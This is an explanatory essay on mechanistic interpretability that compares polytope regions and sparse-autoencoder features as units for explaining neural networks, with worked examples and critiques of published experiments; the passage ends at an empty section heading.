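# Polytopes and sparse dictionary features as units for interpreting neural networks

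## What are the two candidate units?

An artificial neural network is a series of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector, applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the resulting list to the next layer. Training sets the weights, and a language model has billions of them, so nobody can tell from reading them why the model produced one word and not another. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to describe the procedure inside a trained network well enough to predict or change the network's behavior.

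Such an account has to begin by dividing the network into parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps: decompose the network, form hypotheses about what each component does, and test them. Decomposition is necessary because networks are so large. The numbers a layer produces on one input are the coordinates of a point in activation space, which has one dimension per number, often thousands. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) points out that the volume of this space grows exponentially as models get larger, so nobody can search it or list its contents unless it can be split into components that make sense separately. The choice of components also limits the later steps, because no short description will be true of a component that does several unrelated jobs.

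### Single neurons

The neuron is an obvious candidate because it is already a part of the network's architecture. A neuron takes a weighted sum of a layer's inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the neurons are in MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which alternate with attention layers that move information between words. Neuroscientists long treated the single nerve cell as the natural unit of the brain, and early work on artificial networks treated the single neuron the same way.

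Neurons are hard to interpret because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, trained a small language model with one MLP layer of 512 neurons. One of those neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so a researcher learns very little from seeing it fire. Neurons in the older model GPT-2 also seem hard to explain. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 explain GPT-2's roughly 307,000 neurons, in which GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half the variance in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 of them. Some of that failure may be due to GPT-4's limits as an explainer, but Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) still call polysemanticity a key barrier to interpreting language models.

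But the case against neurons is weaker than it looked a few years ago. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest set of units that accounts for how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject. About 200 MLP neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, which put them on par with the learned dictionary units described below. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP layer's output, where a further matrix has already mixed the neurons together, and circuits built from those outputs were about 100 times larger. The result shows that few neurons carry this behaviour, but not that each of them has a single meaning across all text, so the circuit may still be hard to interpret.

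### Polytopes

Looking at neurons one at a time may be a mistake. Many networks use a nonlinear function called the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU neuron is on when the weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias is positive. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. The inputs for which this sum is zero form a hyperplane, a flat boundary with one dimension fewer than the space around it, such as a line in a plane or a plane in ordinary space. The neuron's weights determine the hyperplane's tilt, and the bias determines its position.

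As a small example, two neurons with inputs x₁ and x₂ could compute h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Their boundaries are the lines x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₁ = x₂, which cross at (0.5, 0.5) and divide the plane into four regions. Each region has a two-digit activation pattern, with 1 for a neuron that is on, 0 for one that is off, and h₁ listed first.

| Sample point (x₁, x₂) | Activation pattern | Map that the layer applies in the region | Output at the point |
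|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 11 | (x₁ + x₂ − 1, x₁ − x₂) | (1, 2) |
| (0, 2) | 10 | (x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0.5, 0) | 01 | (0, x₁ − x₂) | (0, 0.5) |
| (0, 0.5) | 00 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Each of the four maps is affine, meaning it multiplies the input by a matrix and adds a constant vector. Any ReLU layer is also affine within each region. With weights W, biases b and activation pattern s, the layer computes diag(s)(Wx + b), where diag(s) is a matrix that keeps the rows of the neurons that are on and zeroes the rest. Because s is the same throughout a region, the layer applies the same affine map to every input there. The layer is nonlinear only because s differs between regions.

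Each region is a polytope, a convex shape with flat sides that may extend to infinity in some directions. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) proposed using these regions, or groups of neighbouring ones, as the basic unit for explaining a network. They call the activation pattern a "spline code". The same idea applies from any layer onward. The neurons from that layer to the output together divide the layer's activation space into polytopes, and within each polytope the rest of the network computes a single affine map.

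The boundaries of neurons in deeper layers can bend. For example, a third neuron, in a second layer, might compute ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1), which turns on where h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1. In polytope 10, h₂ is zero, so the new boundary is the line x₁ + x₂ = 2. In polytope 11, the x₂ terms cancel and the boundary is x₁ = 1. In polytope 01, it is x₁ − x₂ = 1. In polytope 00, h₁ and h₂ are both zero, so the third neuron never turns on. From the upper left, the boundary slopes down to (1, 1), drops vertically to (1, 0), and continues to the lower left. Both bends lie on first-layer boundaries. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) states the general rule that a later neuron's boundary is part of a single hyperplane inside each polytope of the earlier layers, and can bend only where it meets an earlier neuron's boundary.

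The third neuron splits three of the four polytopes and leaves 00 whole, so the plane now has seven. In a single layer with n inputs, m neurons whose hyperplanes are in general position make exactly C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,n) polytopes, where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from m. Ten neurons with two inputs make 56 polytopes. Ten neurons with ten inputs make 1,024, because every pattern of on and off occurs somewhere. Adding a neuron can double the total as long as the inputs outnumber the existing neurons.

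Depth can add many more regions, since a bent boundary can cross another boundary several times where a straight one would cross it once. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) showed that the largest possible number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers, but only polynomially with their width. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) proved a matching upper bound. A network with m inputs and d hidden layers of k ReLU neurons each has a number of regions at most of order k to the power md.

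Real networks stay far below that ceiling. Hanin and Rolnick proved that, under reasonable assumptions about randomly set weights, the average number of polytopes has a bound that depends on the total number of neurons and the number of inputs, but not on depth. They also trained networks on images of handwritten digits and counted the polytopes along a two-dimensional slice of the input space. The count started near half the square of the number of neurons, about 1,800 for a network with three layers of 20, and changed little during training. This count covers only two dimensions, and the bound rises steeply with each dimension added. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, has 239,616 MLP neurons. If each were either on or off, identifying one polytope of the whole model would take 239,616 binary digits.

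Plain ReLU networks are exactly affine within each polytope. Many language models instead use smooth functions such as GELU, which blur the sharp boundaries between polytopes, and attention layers multiply activations together, which the affine description does not cover. Black and colleagues list both as open problems for their proposal.

### Directions and superposition

The competing unit is the feature, a property of the input that the network is supposed to represent, such as the text being in Korean or a curve facing left. Nobody has a satisfactory stricter definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three in *Toy Models of Superposition* without firmly committing to any. On the direction view, each feature has its own fixed vector in activation space, and an activation is the sum of the vectors of the features present, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present.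 The familiar evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models use for words, in which the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". A monosemantic neuron, one that responds to a single thing, is then the special case of a feature whose direction lies along a coordinate axis.

An n-dimensional space can have at most n directions that are all perpendicular to one another. In superposition, a network represents more than n features by using directions that are not all perpendicular. This causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, every feature whose direction is not perpendicular to it also appears slightly active or slightly negative.

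Elhage and colleagues deliberately produced superposition in very small networks. Each network had to compress a list of feature values x into fewer dimensions, h = Wx, and then recover the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Column i of W is the direction of feature i. One network had five features and two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were equally important and each was active on only 5 percent of inputs, the network kept all five, with their directions arranged as a regular pentagon.

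The pentagon shows how a threshold removes interference. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, with a dot product of about 0.31, and the remaining pairs are 144 degrees apart, with a dot product of about −0.81. If the directions have length 1 and only feature 1 is on, with value 1, the five readings before bias and ReLU are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The last four are interference. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and a bias of −0.31 brings the two false positives to zero. The bias also shrinks the true value from 1 to 0.69, and the trained networks compensate by lengthening their vectors.

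This fails when certain features are active together. The vectors of features 1 and 3 add up to a vector that points exactly along feature 2, so after the bias and ReLU the output shows only feature 2. Sparsity matters because it makes such overlaps rare. If the five features are independent and each is active one time in twenty, two or more are active together on only about 2 percent of inputs, and a network can still perform well despite errors on those. Larger spaces also have much more room than a plane, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

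Superposition is a hypothesis that would explain the polysemantic neurons researchers observe, since a network with more features than neurons has to use some neurons for several features. But either can occur without the other. Bricken and colleagues give an example of polysemanticity without superposition. Suppose a model has one neuron, which either fires or does not, and four equally common, mutually exclusive features each call for a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model's average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron.

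Elhage and colleagues also use the word "polytope", but for a different object. Their polytopes are figures whose corners are feature directions, such as the pentagon, or a triangle or tetrahedron in other runs, and they describe how a network packs its features together. The polytopes of Black and colleagues are regions of activation space bounded by neuron thresholds. The pentagon example contains both kinds. The five feature directions form one pentagon, and the five thresholds, drawn as lines in the same plane, divide the plane into sixteen regions. From here on, "polytope" means a region.

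### Sparse autoencoders

Seeing superposition in a toy network is easy, because the experimenter chose the features. In a language model somebody has to find them, and since there may be more features than dimensions, no rotation of the axes will do it. Sparse dictionary learning looks instead for a large set of directions such that each activation is approximately a sum of a few of them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on a large sample of another network's activations. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, it consists of an encoder and a decoder:

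f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the activation, f is a much longer list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Each entry of f is a latent. It has its own row of W_enc, which detects it, and its own column of W_dec, which is its direction. Sharkey and colleagues explain that researchers often prefer the word "latent" to "feature" for these units because "feature" already carries several meanings. The distinction is worth keeping: a latent is what the method found, and a feature is what the network is supposed to represent. Training minimises

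‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction, S penalises using many latents, and λ sets the balance between the two. The function σ comes in three common versions. Write zᵢ for the value that latent i has before σ acts on it.

- ReLU: fᵢ = max(0, zᵢ). The penalty S is the sum of the coefficients, known as the L1 norm.
- JumpReLU: fᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ is above a threshold θᵢ, and 0 otherwise. Each latent learns its own positive threshold, and S is simply the number of active latents, known as L0.
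- TopK: fᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ is among the K largest values, and 0 otherwise. No penalty is necessary, because K fixes the number of active latents.

ReLU came first. Bricken and colleagues used it to train dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on their 512-neuron layer. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) also used it. ReLU has the weakness already seen in the pentagon. If a latent reads 1 when its feature is present and 0.31 when only a neighbour is present, excluding the neighbour means lowering the bias by 0.31, which cuts the true reading to 0.69. The L1 penalty shrinks coefficients further, because it grows with their size as well as their number. A JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 0.4 would output 0 for the neighbour and the full 1 for the feature.

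Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used TopK to avoid the same shrinkage and trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations. With TopK, a latent can switch off merely because another latent's value has risen. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes replacing TopK with JumpReLU after training so that each latent could be computed independently of the rest. With either activation function, the encoder is a layer of thresholded units, so it divides activation space into cells of its own, which matters for any claim that SAEs do without regions.

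### Where the two accounts disagree

The sample points in the two-neuron layer illustrate the disagreement. The points (0.5, 0) and (2, 0) lie in the same direction from the origin. If that direction stands for a feature, the feature is present at both points and is four times as strong at (2, 0). Yet the points fall in different polytopes, 01 and 11, and the layer's outputs there, (0, 0.5) and (1, 2), point in different directions, so the next layer's input changes in direction as well as size. Describing the layer's input by its direction alone misses this change. Polytopes capture it exactly, but they require a separate affine map for every combination of neurons that can be on together, whereas a dictionary needs one entry per feature. Which of the two units, if either, should researchers use in their explanations?

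## What did the polytope proposal predict, and what did its tests find?

The case for polytopes begins with an experiment on directions. Black and colleagues, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, gave pictures to InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. They multiplied each picture's activation vector in a hidden layer by a constant, then ran the rest of the network. This changes the vector's length but not its direction. If the direction encodes the meaning and the length only the strength, the predicted class should stay the same, but it often changed. When they scaled up the activation for a picture of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah.

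In a linear network, scaling a hidden activation multiplies every class score by the same factor, so the top class stays the same. In a ReLU network the top class can change, because scaling can switch later neurons on or off, as it did in the two-neuron layer described earlier. Black and colleagues inferred that a direction keeps its meaning only over some range of lengths, which they called a "distribution of validity". Describing a feature as a direction leaves that range unspecified. They wanted to know the range because a model may behave unpredictably outside it.

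The cougar result is only modest evidence against directions, because cheetahs and cougars are both big cats. Black and colleagues observed that scaling often leads to a related class, and they counted this in favour of the direction view. Some readers also objected that a network shouldn't be expected to work properly on activations far larger than those it normally produces. Black and colleagues agreed, and replied that this was why they made their proposal, since an account of directions ought to include where the normal range ends.

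Thresholds only partly explain why length matters. Nair and Hinton (2010), in *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, pointed out that scaling cannot switch any neuron on or off if all the biases are zero. When every input doubles, positive weighted sums stay positive, so the neurons that are on double their output and the rest stay off, through every layer. They used this property to build a face-matching network that ignores the overall intensity of a photograph. Length therefore matters only because of biases, and a bias can change a prediction even when no neuron switches.

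A class change under scaling does not by itself show that the activation has entered a different polytope. In the two-neuron layer, the points (2, 0) and (4, 0) lie in the same direction and in the same polytope, 11, where the layer's outputs are (1, 2) and (3, 4). If a classifier gives class A a score of 1.5h₁ and class B a score of h₂, it picks B at (2, 0), by 2 to 1.5, and A at (4, 0), by 4.5 to 4. The class changes at (3, 0), where there is no polytope boundary, because the bias of −1 in h₁ matters less as the vector grows.

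### Earlier work on regions

Nair and Hinton described the regions before Black and colleagues did. They viewed a layer of rectified units as a very large collection of linear models, one for each combination of units that are on, and were interested in how few units this requires. If a conventional mixture model needs 10 components to describe pictures of single digits, it needs 100 for pictures of two independent digits, whereas the number of rectified units has to grow only linearly. A few years later, in *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks* (2014), Srivastava, Masci and colleagues treated the activation patterns as data and tested how much information about the input they contain.

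*Mad Max* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2018) supplied the mathematics that Black and colleagues relied on most. A spline is a function made of simple pieces joined together. Fitting one normally means choosing both the pieces and where they meet, which is difficult in many dimensions. A ReLU neuron avoids this problem because it outputs the larger of two affine functions, 0 and w·x + b, so the boundary falls wherever the two are equal. Balestriero and Baraniuk proved that a large class of networks are compositions of functions of this kind. They also linked the regions formed by these boundaries to vector quantization, a compression method that replaces each point with the label of the region it falls in, and proposed measuring how different two inputs are by comparing their labels.

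*From Hard to Soft* (2018), by the same two researchers, extends the theory to smooth activation functions by replacing the ones and zeros with probabilities. A GELU neuron multiplies its weighted sum z by the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. When z is 0.5, that probability is about 0.69, so the neuron is in effect 69 percent on. GPT-2, the language model used in the tests below, has GELU neurons, so a binary code can only approximate their state.

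### Why groups of polytopes?

A single polytope is too small to be a useful unit of meaning, since two pictures of the same dog will almost certainly fall in different polytopes. Black and colleagues therefore proposed using groups of nearby polytopes that implement similar maps as the unit. They compared polytopes to atoms and the groups to molecules. The proposal depends on nearby polytopes having similar maps, which there is good reason to expect.

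Two polytopes that share a side normally differ in the state of one neuron. With all the other neurons' states fixed, that neuron's weighted sum is an affine function of the activation, w·x + b, and each unit of its output changes the network's final output by some fixed vector v. The maps in the two polytopes therefore differ by

v(w·x + b)

On the shared side, w·x + b is zero, so the maps agree there. Their outputs diverge in proportion to the distance from that side. The difference between their matrices is vwᵀ. Its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is the length of v times the length of w, so one flip changes the matrix only slightly unless the neuron has unusually large weights.

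Each further flip adds to the difference. In the two-neuron layer, the matrices of polytopes 11 and 10 differ by a norm of about 1.41, and those of 11 and 00, which differ in both neurons, differ by a norm of 2. The number of neurons in which two activation patterns differ is their Hamming distance. Black and colleagues use it as a stand-in for how different the maps are, and claim only that this holds on average. Hamming distance weights every neuron equally, so flipping a neuron that strongly affects the output counts the same as flipping one that barely affects it.

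The polytope proposal is compatible with using directions. Vectors in neighbouring polytopes usually point in similar directions, and within one polytope Black and colleagues regard the polytope and direction views as identical. That is right except for the constant term that changed the class at (3, 0). Black and colleagues added claims about where directions stop working and where one meaning ends and another begins. They tested three of these claims on InceptionV1, and one of the three on GPT-2 small as well.

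### Small regions and single meanings

One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both dog noses and metal poles. The polytope account predicts that pictures of noses and pictures of poles fall in separate regions, each with a single meaning, and that the neuron responds to both because both regions extend some way along its axis. More generally, it predicts that a polysemantic direction overlaps with several monosemantic regions.

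To look for such regions, Black and colleagues used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups densely packed data points into clusters. For InceptionV1, they clustered the vectors of channel values at one fixed position in the image. For GPT-2 small, they took six tokens (words or parts of words) from each text in a sample of the Pile, a large collection of documents, and clustered the tokens by their 3,072 values in an MLP layer. They then looked at the examples in each cluster and judged that most clusters had something in common. Some clusters in the image model contained a particular type of animal, while the language model had clusters for DNA strings and, in later layers, for specific emotional states.

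They also clustered activation patterns instead of activations, using Hamming distance to measure closeness. These clusters made sense too. Clusters in early layers of GPT-2 grouped "http" with "https", and clusters in later layers grouped different terms for the patients in medical trials, references to figures and tables, or spans of time. Each digit in a pattern is a one or a zero that records which side of a boundary the activation is on. Thousands of these constraints together confine the activation to a small part of the space, so the pattern keeps much of the information about its length as well as its direction.

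These judgements come from reading examples, and Black and colleagues say most of the clusters are monosemantic but give no proportion. Some labels are tentative. For example, they suggest that one cluster responds to words followed by commas, then add "or conjunctive pronouns?"

Srivastava and colleagues had measured something similar. They trained a network with three hidden layers on MNIST, which contains images of handwritten digits, and recorded only which of the 1,000 units in the last hidden layer were on or off. The patterns for the 10,000 test images formed ten clear clusters, one for each digit, while the same layer of an untrained network showed no structure. They then classified each test image by finding the training images with the most similar patterns. This made 158 errors, compared with 161 for the network's own output. The activation values mattered more on harder images.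 On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with a type of unit called maxout, the error rate was 43.6 percent using the patterns and 37.5 percent using the activation values.

*The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) tested whether eight neurons in a language model could predict for which tokens a layer's nonlinearity matters most. Predictions from the neurons' on/off states were right 79.2 percent of the time and predictions from their exact values 78.8 percent, so the exact values evidently added nothing for this purpose. Neither version predicts much, though. A quarter of the tokens counted as ones where the nonlinearity matters, so if the test data kept that proportion, always answering "no" would be right 75 percent of the time.

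In a separate test, Black and colleagues compared regions with directions, and directions did well. They used non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) to extract 64 directions from layer 4 of GPT-2 small. NMF approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a fixed set of directions, with no negative weights. For each direction, they found the activations that pointed most nearly along it and checked which clusters those activations belonged to. If meaning depended strongly on the polytope, even a good direction should pass through regions with different meanings. Most of the 64 directions appeared to have one meaning, as did directions found the same way in InceptionV1, while individual neurons still looked highly polysemantic. Black and colleagues concluded that some directions mean the same thing across all the polytopes of a layer. The test covers only the activation lengths that occur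 on ordinary text, so it does not contradict the cougar experiment. However, researchers mostly want to explain what networks do on ordinary text.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, raised the more basic objection that the clustering evidence may show only that a model gives similar inputs similar activation vectors. That is undisputed, and it would also be true if features were directions, since two inputs with the same features at the same strengths would have the same activation. Black and colleagues themselves note that any algorithm that groups sufficiently close activations should produce monosemantic clusters.

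Clustering the patterns does not answer the objection, because similar inputs would have similar patterns even if the boundaries were random and reflected nothing the network had learned. A random hyperplane through the origin separates two vectors with a probability equal to the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. With thousands of such hyperplanes, the patterns of two vectors 18 degrees apart would differ in about a tenth of their digits, and those of two vectors at right angles in about half.

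To distinguish the polytope view from the direction view, Nanda proposed projecting activations onto a single polysemantic direction and checking whether the resulting numbers form separate clusters, each with its own meaning. If they do, meaning changes with position along a line, which the direction view does not allow for. Nanda thought this result would be surprising and would strongly support polytopes. Another useful test would compare the network's activation patterns with patterns from an equal number of random hyperplanes applied to the same activations. If both cluster equally well, the position of the network's own boundaries adds nothing. Srivastava and colleagues' untrained network does not isolate the effect of the boundaries, because its activations also differ.

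### Boundaries between classes

If boundaries are related to meaning, there should be more of them between a dog and a teapot than between two dogs. Black and colleagues gave two reasons to expect this. First, thresholds suppress interference between features in superposition, so they should lie between the directions of those features. Second, networks need nonlinearities to separate classes that no single flat boundary can separate. Suppose class A lies at −1 and 1 on a line, and class B lies at 0. The sum ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(−x − 0.5) is 0.5 for A and 0 for B, and its boundaries, at −0.5 and 0.5, lie between the classes. However, the second reason supports only a tendency for boundaries to lie between classes, because ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) also separates A from B, and both of its boundaries are at 0, where B lies.

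Looking at the boundaries directly does not help much. Black and colleagues cut a flat slice through the 40,768-dimensional input space of a late layer in InceptionV1, passing through the activations of three images, and computed the pattern at each point of a 4,096 by 4,096 grid. The boundaries were densest between the three images, but there were too many to compare classes by eye.

Black and colleagues roughly estimated the density of polytope boundaries between pairs of images by dividing the Hamming distance between their activation patterns by the straight-line distance between their activations. In the trained network, this density was lower for pairs from the same class than for pairs from different classes, but in an untrained network it was not. The difference in the trained network was very unlikely to be due to chance (Welch's t(1873.3) = −14.7, p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶), but the p-value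 depends on the number of pairs as well as the size of the effect, and Black and colleagues call the difference small.

The effect was larger in layers closer to the output. This was expected, because early layers represent lines and curves, which differ a great deal between two pictures of dogs, while later layers represent features the pictures share, such as fur and faces. This trend is probably the paper's best evidence for the proposal, because it follows from the idea that polytope boundaries track whatever the layer represents.

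However, the Hamming distance misses both crossings when a straight line crosses a neuron's bent boundary twice, because the neuron ends in its original state. This happens in the three-neuron example given earlier, on the path straight down from (0, 2.5) to (0, −1.5). The third neuron switches off, the first switches off, the second switches on and the third switches on again. The path makes four crossings, but the patterns at its ends, 101 and 011, differ in only two digits. *The Space Between* (2025) gives a more extreme case, in which two regions are closer to each other in Hamming distance than to a region that lies between them.

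Dividing by distance may also fail to remove the effect of distance. Suppose again that the boundaries are random hyperplanes through the origin, and that all activations have the same length. The number of boundaries between two activations is then proportional to the angle between them, but the straight-line distance grows more slowly than the angle. A pair at 90 degrees would have about 6 percent more boundaries per unit of distance than a pair at 60 degrees. Activations for pictures from different classes tend to be further apart, so they could show a slightly higher density even if the boundaries had no connection with meaning.

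An artefact of this kind should also appear in an untrained network, but the untrained network in this study may not have been able to show it. Black and colleagues mention, when describing another experiment, that the network's activations converged on the same output whatever the input, so little difference between classes may have remained to measure by the later layers. Comparing only pairs with the same distance and angle would be more convincing.

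Black and colleagues also checked the result by moving gradually from one image's activation to another's along a curved path and sampling the density around each point. Averaged over 200 such paths for each layer, the results were similar. In one early layer, the density was highest midway, where the path passed through several other classes, but they describe this trend as relatively weak. There is also a less interesting explanation for the early layers, which is that a point midway between two activations may be unlike anything the network normally produces. They interpret the rise in density there as a sign that the path had left the usual range.

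### Where a direction loses its meaning

The prediction closest to the original argument is that polytope boundaries provide the missing limits on where a direction keeps its meaning. If a direction loses its meaning when the network begins to apply a very different map, then the network's predicted class should change as a scaled activation crosses many closely spaced boundaries, and stay the same elsewhere.

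Black and colleagues scaled activations from an early layer of InceptionV1 up and down, and plotted the density of polytope boundaries alongside the class scores. The density peaked about halfway between the original activation and the origin. When they scaled activations up, the density fell steadily, but the predicted class kept changing even at large magnitudes, where there were few boundaries. They considered the prediction only partly confirmed, and concluded that boundaries seem to mark the inner limit of a direction's range but not the outer one.

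The outer result is less puzzling given how biases work. As an activation x is scaled up by a factor t, a neuron in the next layer can switch only once, at t = −b/(w·x), and only if that number is positive. Later neurons can switch more often, but the total number of switches in a ReLU network is finite, so every ray from the origin ends in an unbounded polytope. In that last polytope, each class score has the form at + c. The constants c matter less as t grows, and the leading class can change when one score overtakes another. With k classes, this can happen up to k − 1 times without crossing a polytope boundary. Black and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that a long vector can move far even when the transformation applied to it is small. Either way, the density of boundaries cannot show how far an activation can safely be scaled up, and the change from cougar to cheetah came from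 scaling up.

The inner limit is also open to doubt. Black and colleagues found the same peak when they replaced the real activation with random noise, which presumably has no meaning to lose. The boundaries appear to form a shell around the origin in every direction they tried. The untrained network had no such peak, so training must produce the shell. They were not sure why, but suspected it was connected to the fact that most of the volume of a high-dimensional sphere is near its surface. Because the shell surrounds meaningful and meaningless directions alike, it may reflect the typical size of activations, but it gives little information about any particular feature. The inner limit may also matter less for transformers, whose normalization layers rescale activations.

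### Larger regions in newer models

Later work on language models has found regions with a clearer link to meaning by measuring the model's output instead of counting boundaries. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) studied OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They moved the activation after the first layer in a straight line from its value for one prompt to its value for another, and measured how far the final output moved. In Qwen2-0.5B, when the prompts called for different next words, the output hardly changed at first, jumped near the middle, and then hardly changed again. For similar prompts it changed gradually. Models with random weights showed no such jumps, and the jumps became sharper with training and with model size. Janiak and colleagues also compared the signs of gates in the model's last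 layer, which they treat as the equivalent of on and off. Hundreds or thousands of gates typically differed between the two ends of a path that contained only one jump. Although this work did not repeat the 2022 tests, it supports using a group of polytopes rather than a single one as the unit of meaning. It also suggests that most boundaries make little difference to the output, in which case counting them all equally is a poor way to find the groups.

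## Can polytopes be combined the way features can?

Even if researchers could find groups of polytopes that each had a single meaning, they would still need to explain inputs that mix several meanings, as almost every input does. A unit is compositional if it keeps its meaning when combined with others, so that a few units can describe many cases. Directions seem to be compositional, since two vectors can be added. It is harder to see how to combine two regions, a problem that a commenter raised when Black and colleagues posted their proposal online.

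### The objection

The commenter wanted to combine what a network has learned about sunny days with a photo of a duck to get a duck on a sunny day. If features are directions, this can be described as adding the "sunny day" vector to the activation for the duck. But if meaning belongs to polytopes, photos of sunny days are scattered over a great many of them, and the commenter could not see how to extract what the photos share or apply it to the duck.

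According to the objection behind this example, an explanation of a whole network has to reuse its parts across inputs, or it becomes a list of cases. But each activation lies in exactly one polytope, so the photo cannot be in both a "duck" polytope and a "sunny day" polytope. It needs its own "duck on a sunny day" polytope, and no known operation produces that polytope from the other two.

The number of labels needed for regions can grow quickly with the number of features. Twenty independent features, each on or off, need 20 directions in a dictionary, but up to 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 region labels if every combination falls in a different region. Sparsity reduces this number a lot, since only 1,351 combinations have three or fewer of the 20 features on. But a language model probably has far more than 20 features, and 10,000 features form about 50 million pairs and many more triples.

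Black and colleagues conceded much of this. They noted that clustering is already a kind of dictionary learning, with one entry per cluster and only one entry active at a time (k = 1). They called this clearly suboptimal and wanted a larger k. They also acknowledged that their account did not yet describe a network in terms of features that could be understood independently.

Lee Sharkey, one of the paper's two lead authors, cautioned that a small region has one meaning at one level of abstraction, but that meaning may be a combination of features, which clustering will not separate. A cluster of ducks on sunny days would therefore count as monosemantic. So finding clusters with a single meaning in the clustering experiments is weak evidence that regions can serve as reusable parts.

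### Do activation patterns have reusable parts?

It is true that an activation lies in only one polytope, but neighbouring polytopes have nearly identical activation patterns, and their maps are built from the same parts. For a single ReLU layer followed by a linear output, the map in any polytope is, apart from a constant,

Σᵢ sᵢvᵢ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

where s is the activation pattern and vᵢ is the effect of neuron i's output on the final output. Twenty neurons with 20 or more inputs can produce all 1,048,576 polytopes, yet 20 terms are enough to build every one of the maps. In this sense the maps are compositional. The trouble is that the terms are single neurons, and polytopes were supposed to be an improvement on those.

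The commenter suggested a different kind of part, a partial pattern that fixes the states of some neurons and leaves the rest free. For example, photos of sunny days might have some subset of neurons in the same state, and putting those neurons in that state could make the duck photo sunnier. Each partial pattern covers many polytopes, so one input can match several of these patterns at once, and 20 features would need only 20 patterns.

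This avoids the problem of exclusive regions, but two partial patterns may be impossible to combine. They may require the same neuron to be in different states, which is likely if neurons are polysemantic. They may also conflict without sharing a neuron. In the three-neuron network described earlier, for example, no input can turn both first-layer neurons off and the third neuron on.

Sharkey suggested running dictionary learning on activation patterns, instead of clustering them, to find directions in the space of patterns. Since a pattern covers several layers, each direction would roughly describe a pathway through the network. If every neuron belonged to only one pathway, adding up the pathways would explain how the network works. However, Sharkey strongly expected the pathways to interact and did not know how to solve this problem.

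The arithmetic of deep networks supports his worry. In a network with two hidden layers, a signal can pass through neuron i in the first and neuron j in the second only if both are on, so the matrix for a polytope contains a term multiplied by sᵢtⱼ, where t is the second layer's pattern. Suppose one direction in pattern space turns on neuron i and another turns on neuron j. Combining them opens the route and adds a term to the map that neither direction produces alone, so adding patterns is not the same as adding their maps. Two layers of 20 neurons have 400 such routes, and three layers have 8,000. Some set of pathways might still interact rarely enough to be useful, but Black and colleagues left this for future work.

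### Does every combination behave like a new feature?

Black and colleagues also challenged the idea that features combine predictably. Each combination of features in superposition produces its own pattern of interference, and the network's thresholds affect each pattern differently. In the pentagon network, for example, features 1 and 3 together produced the output for feature 2 alone. If every combination has effects that its parts do not predict, every combination behaves like a separate feature, and giving each its own label is less wasteful than it looks.

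They expected, however, that the interactions would have statistical and geometric structure that researchers could learn. They also accepted that polytopes might be unnecessary if interference were always negligible on the inputs a network receives. So the strength of the argument depends on how large the interference is on those inputs.

If feature directions are random, we can roughly estimate the interference between features. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, 50 active features of strength 1 typically shift the reading of an absent feature by √(50/4,096), or about 0.11. The interference would exceed a threshold of 0.4 about once in 7,000 readings, so reading 16,000 features would produce two or three false positives per input. This is a nuisance, but it hardly makes each combination a new feature. The pentagon is misleading here because it has only two dimensions. However, feature directions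 in trained networks are not random, and related features may lie much closer together and occur together more often, so the real number of false positives could be considerably higher.

Some interactions between features are also intended. For example, a network should respond to "not good" differently from how it responds to "not" or "good" alone. A dictionary of the layer's inputs can list both features without describing what the next layer does with the pair.

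### Do sparse autoencoders find the parts?

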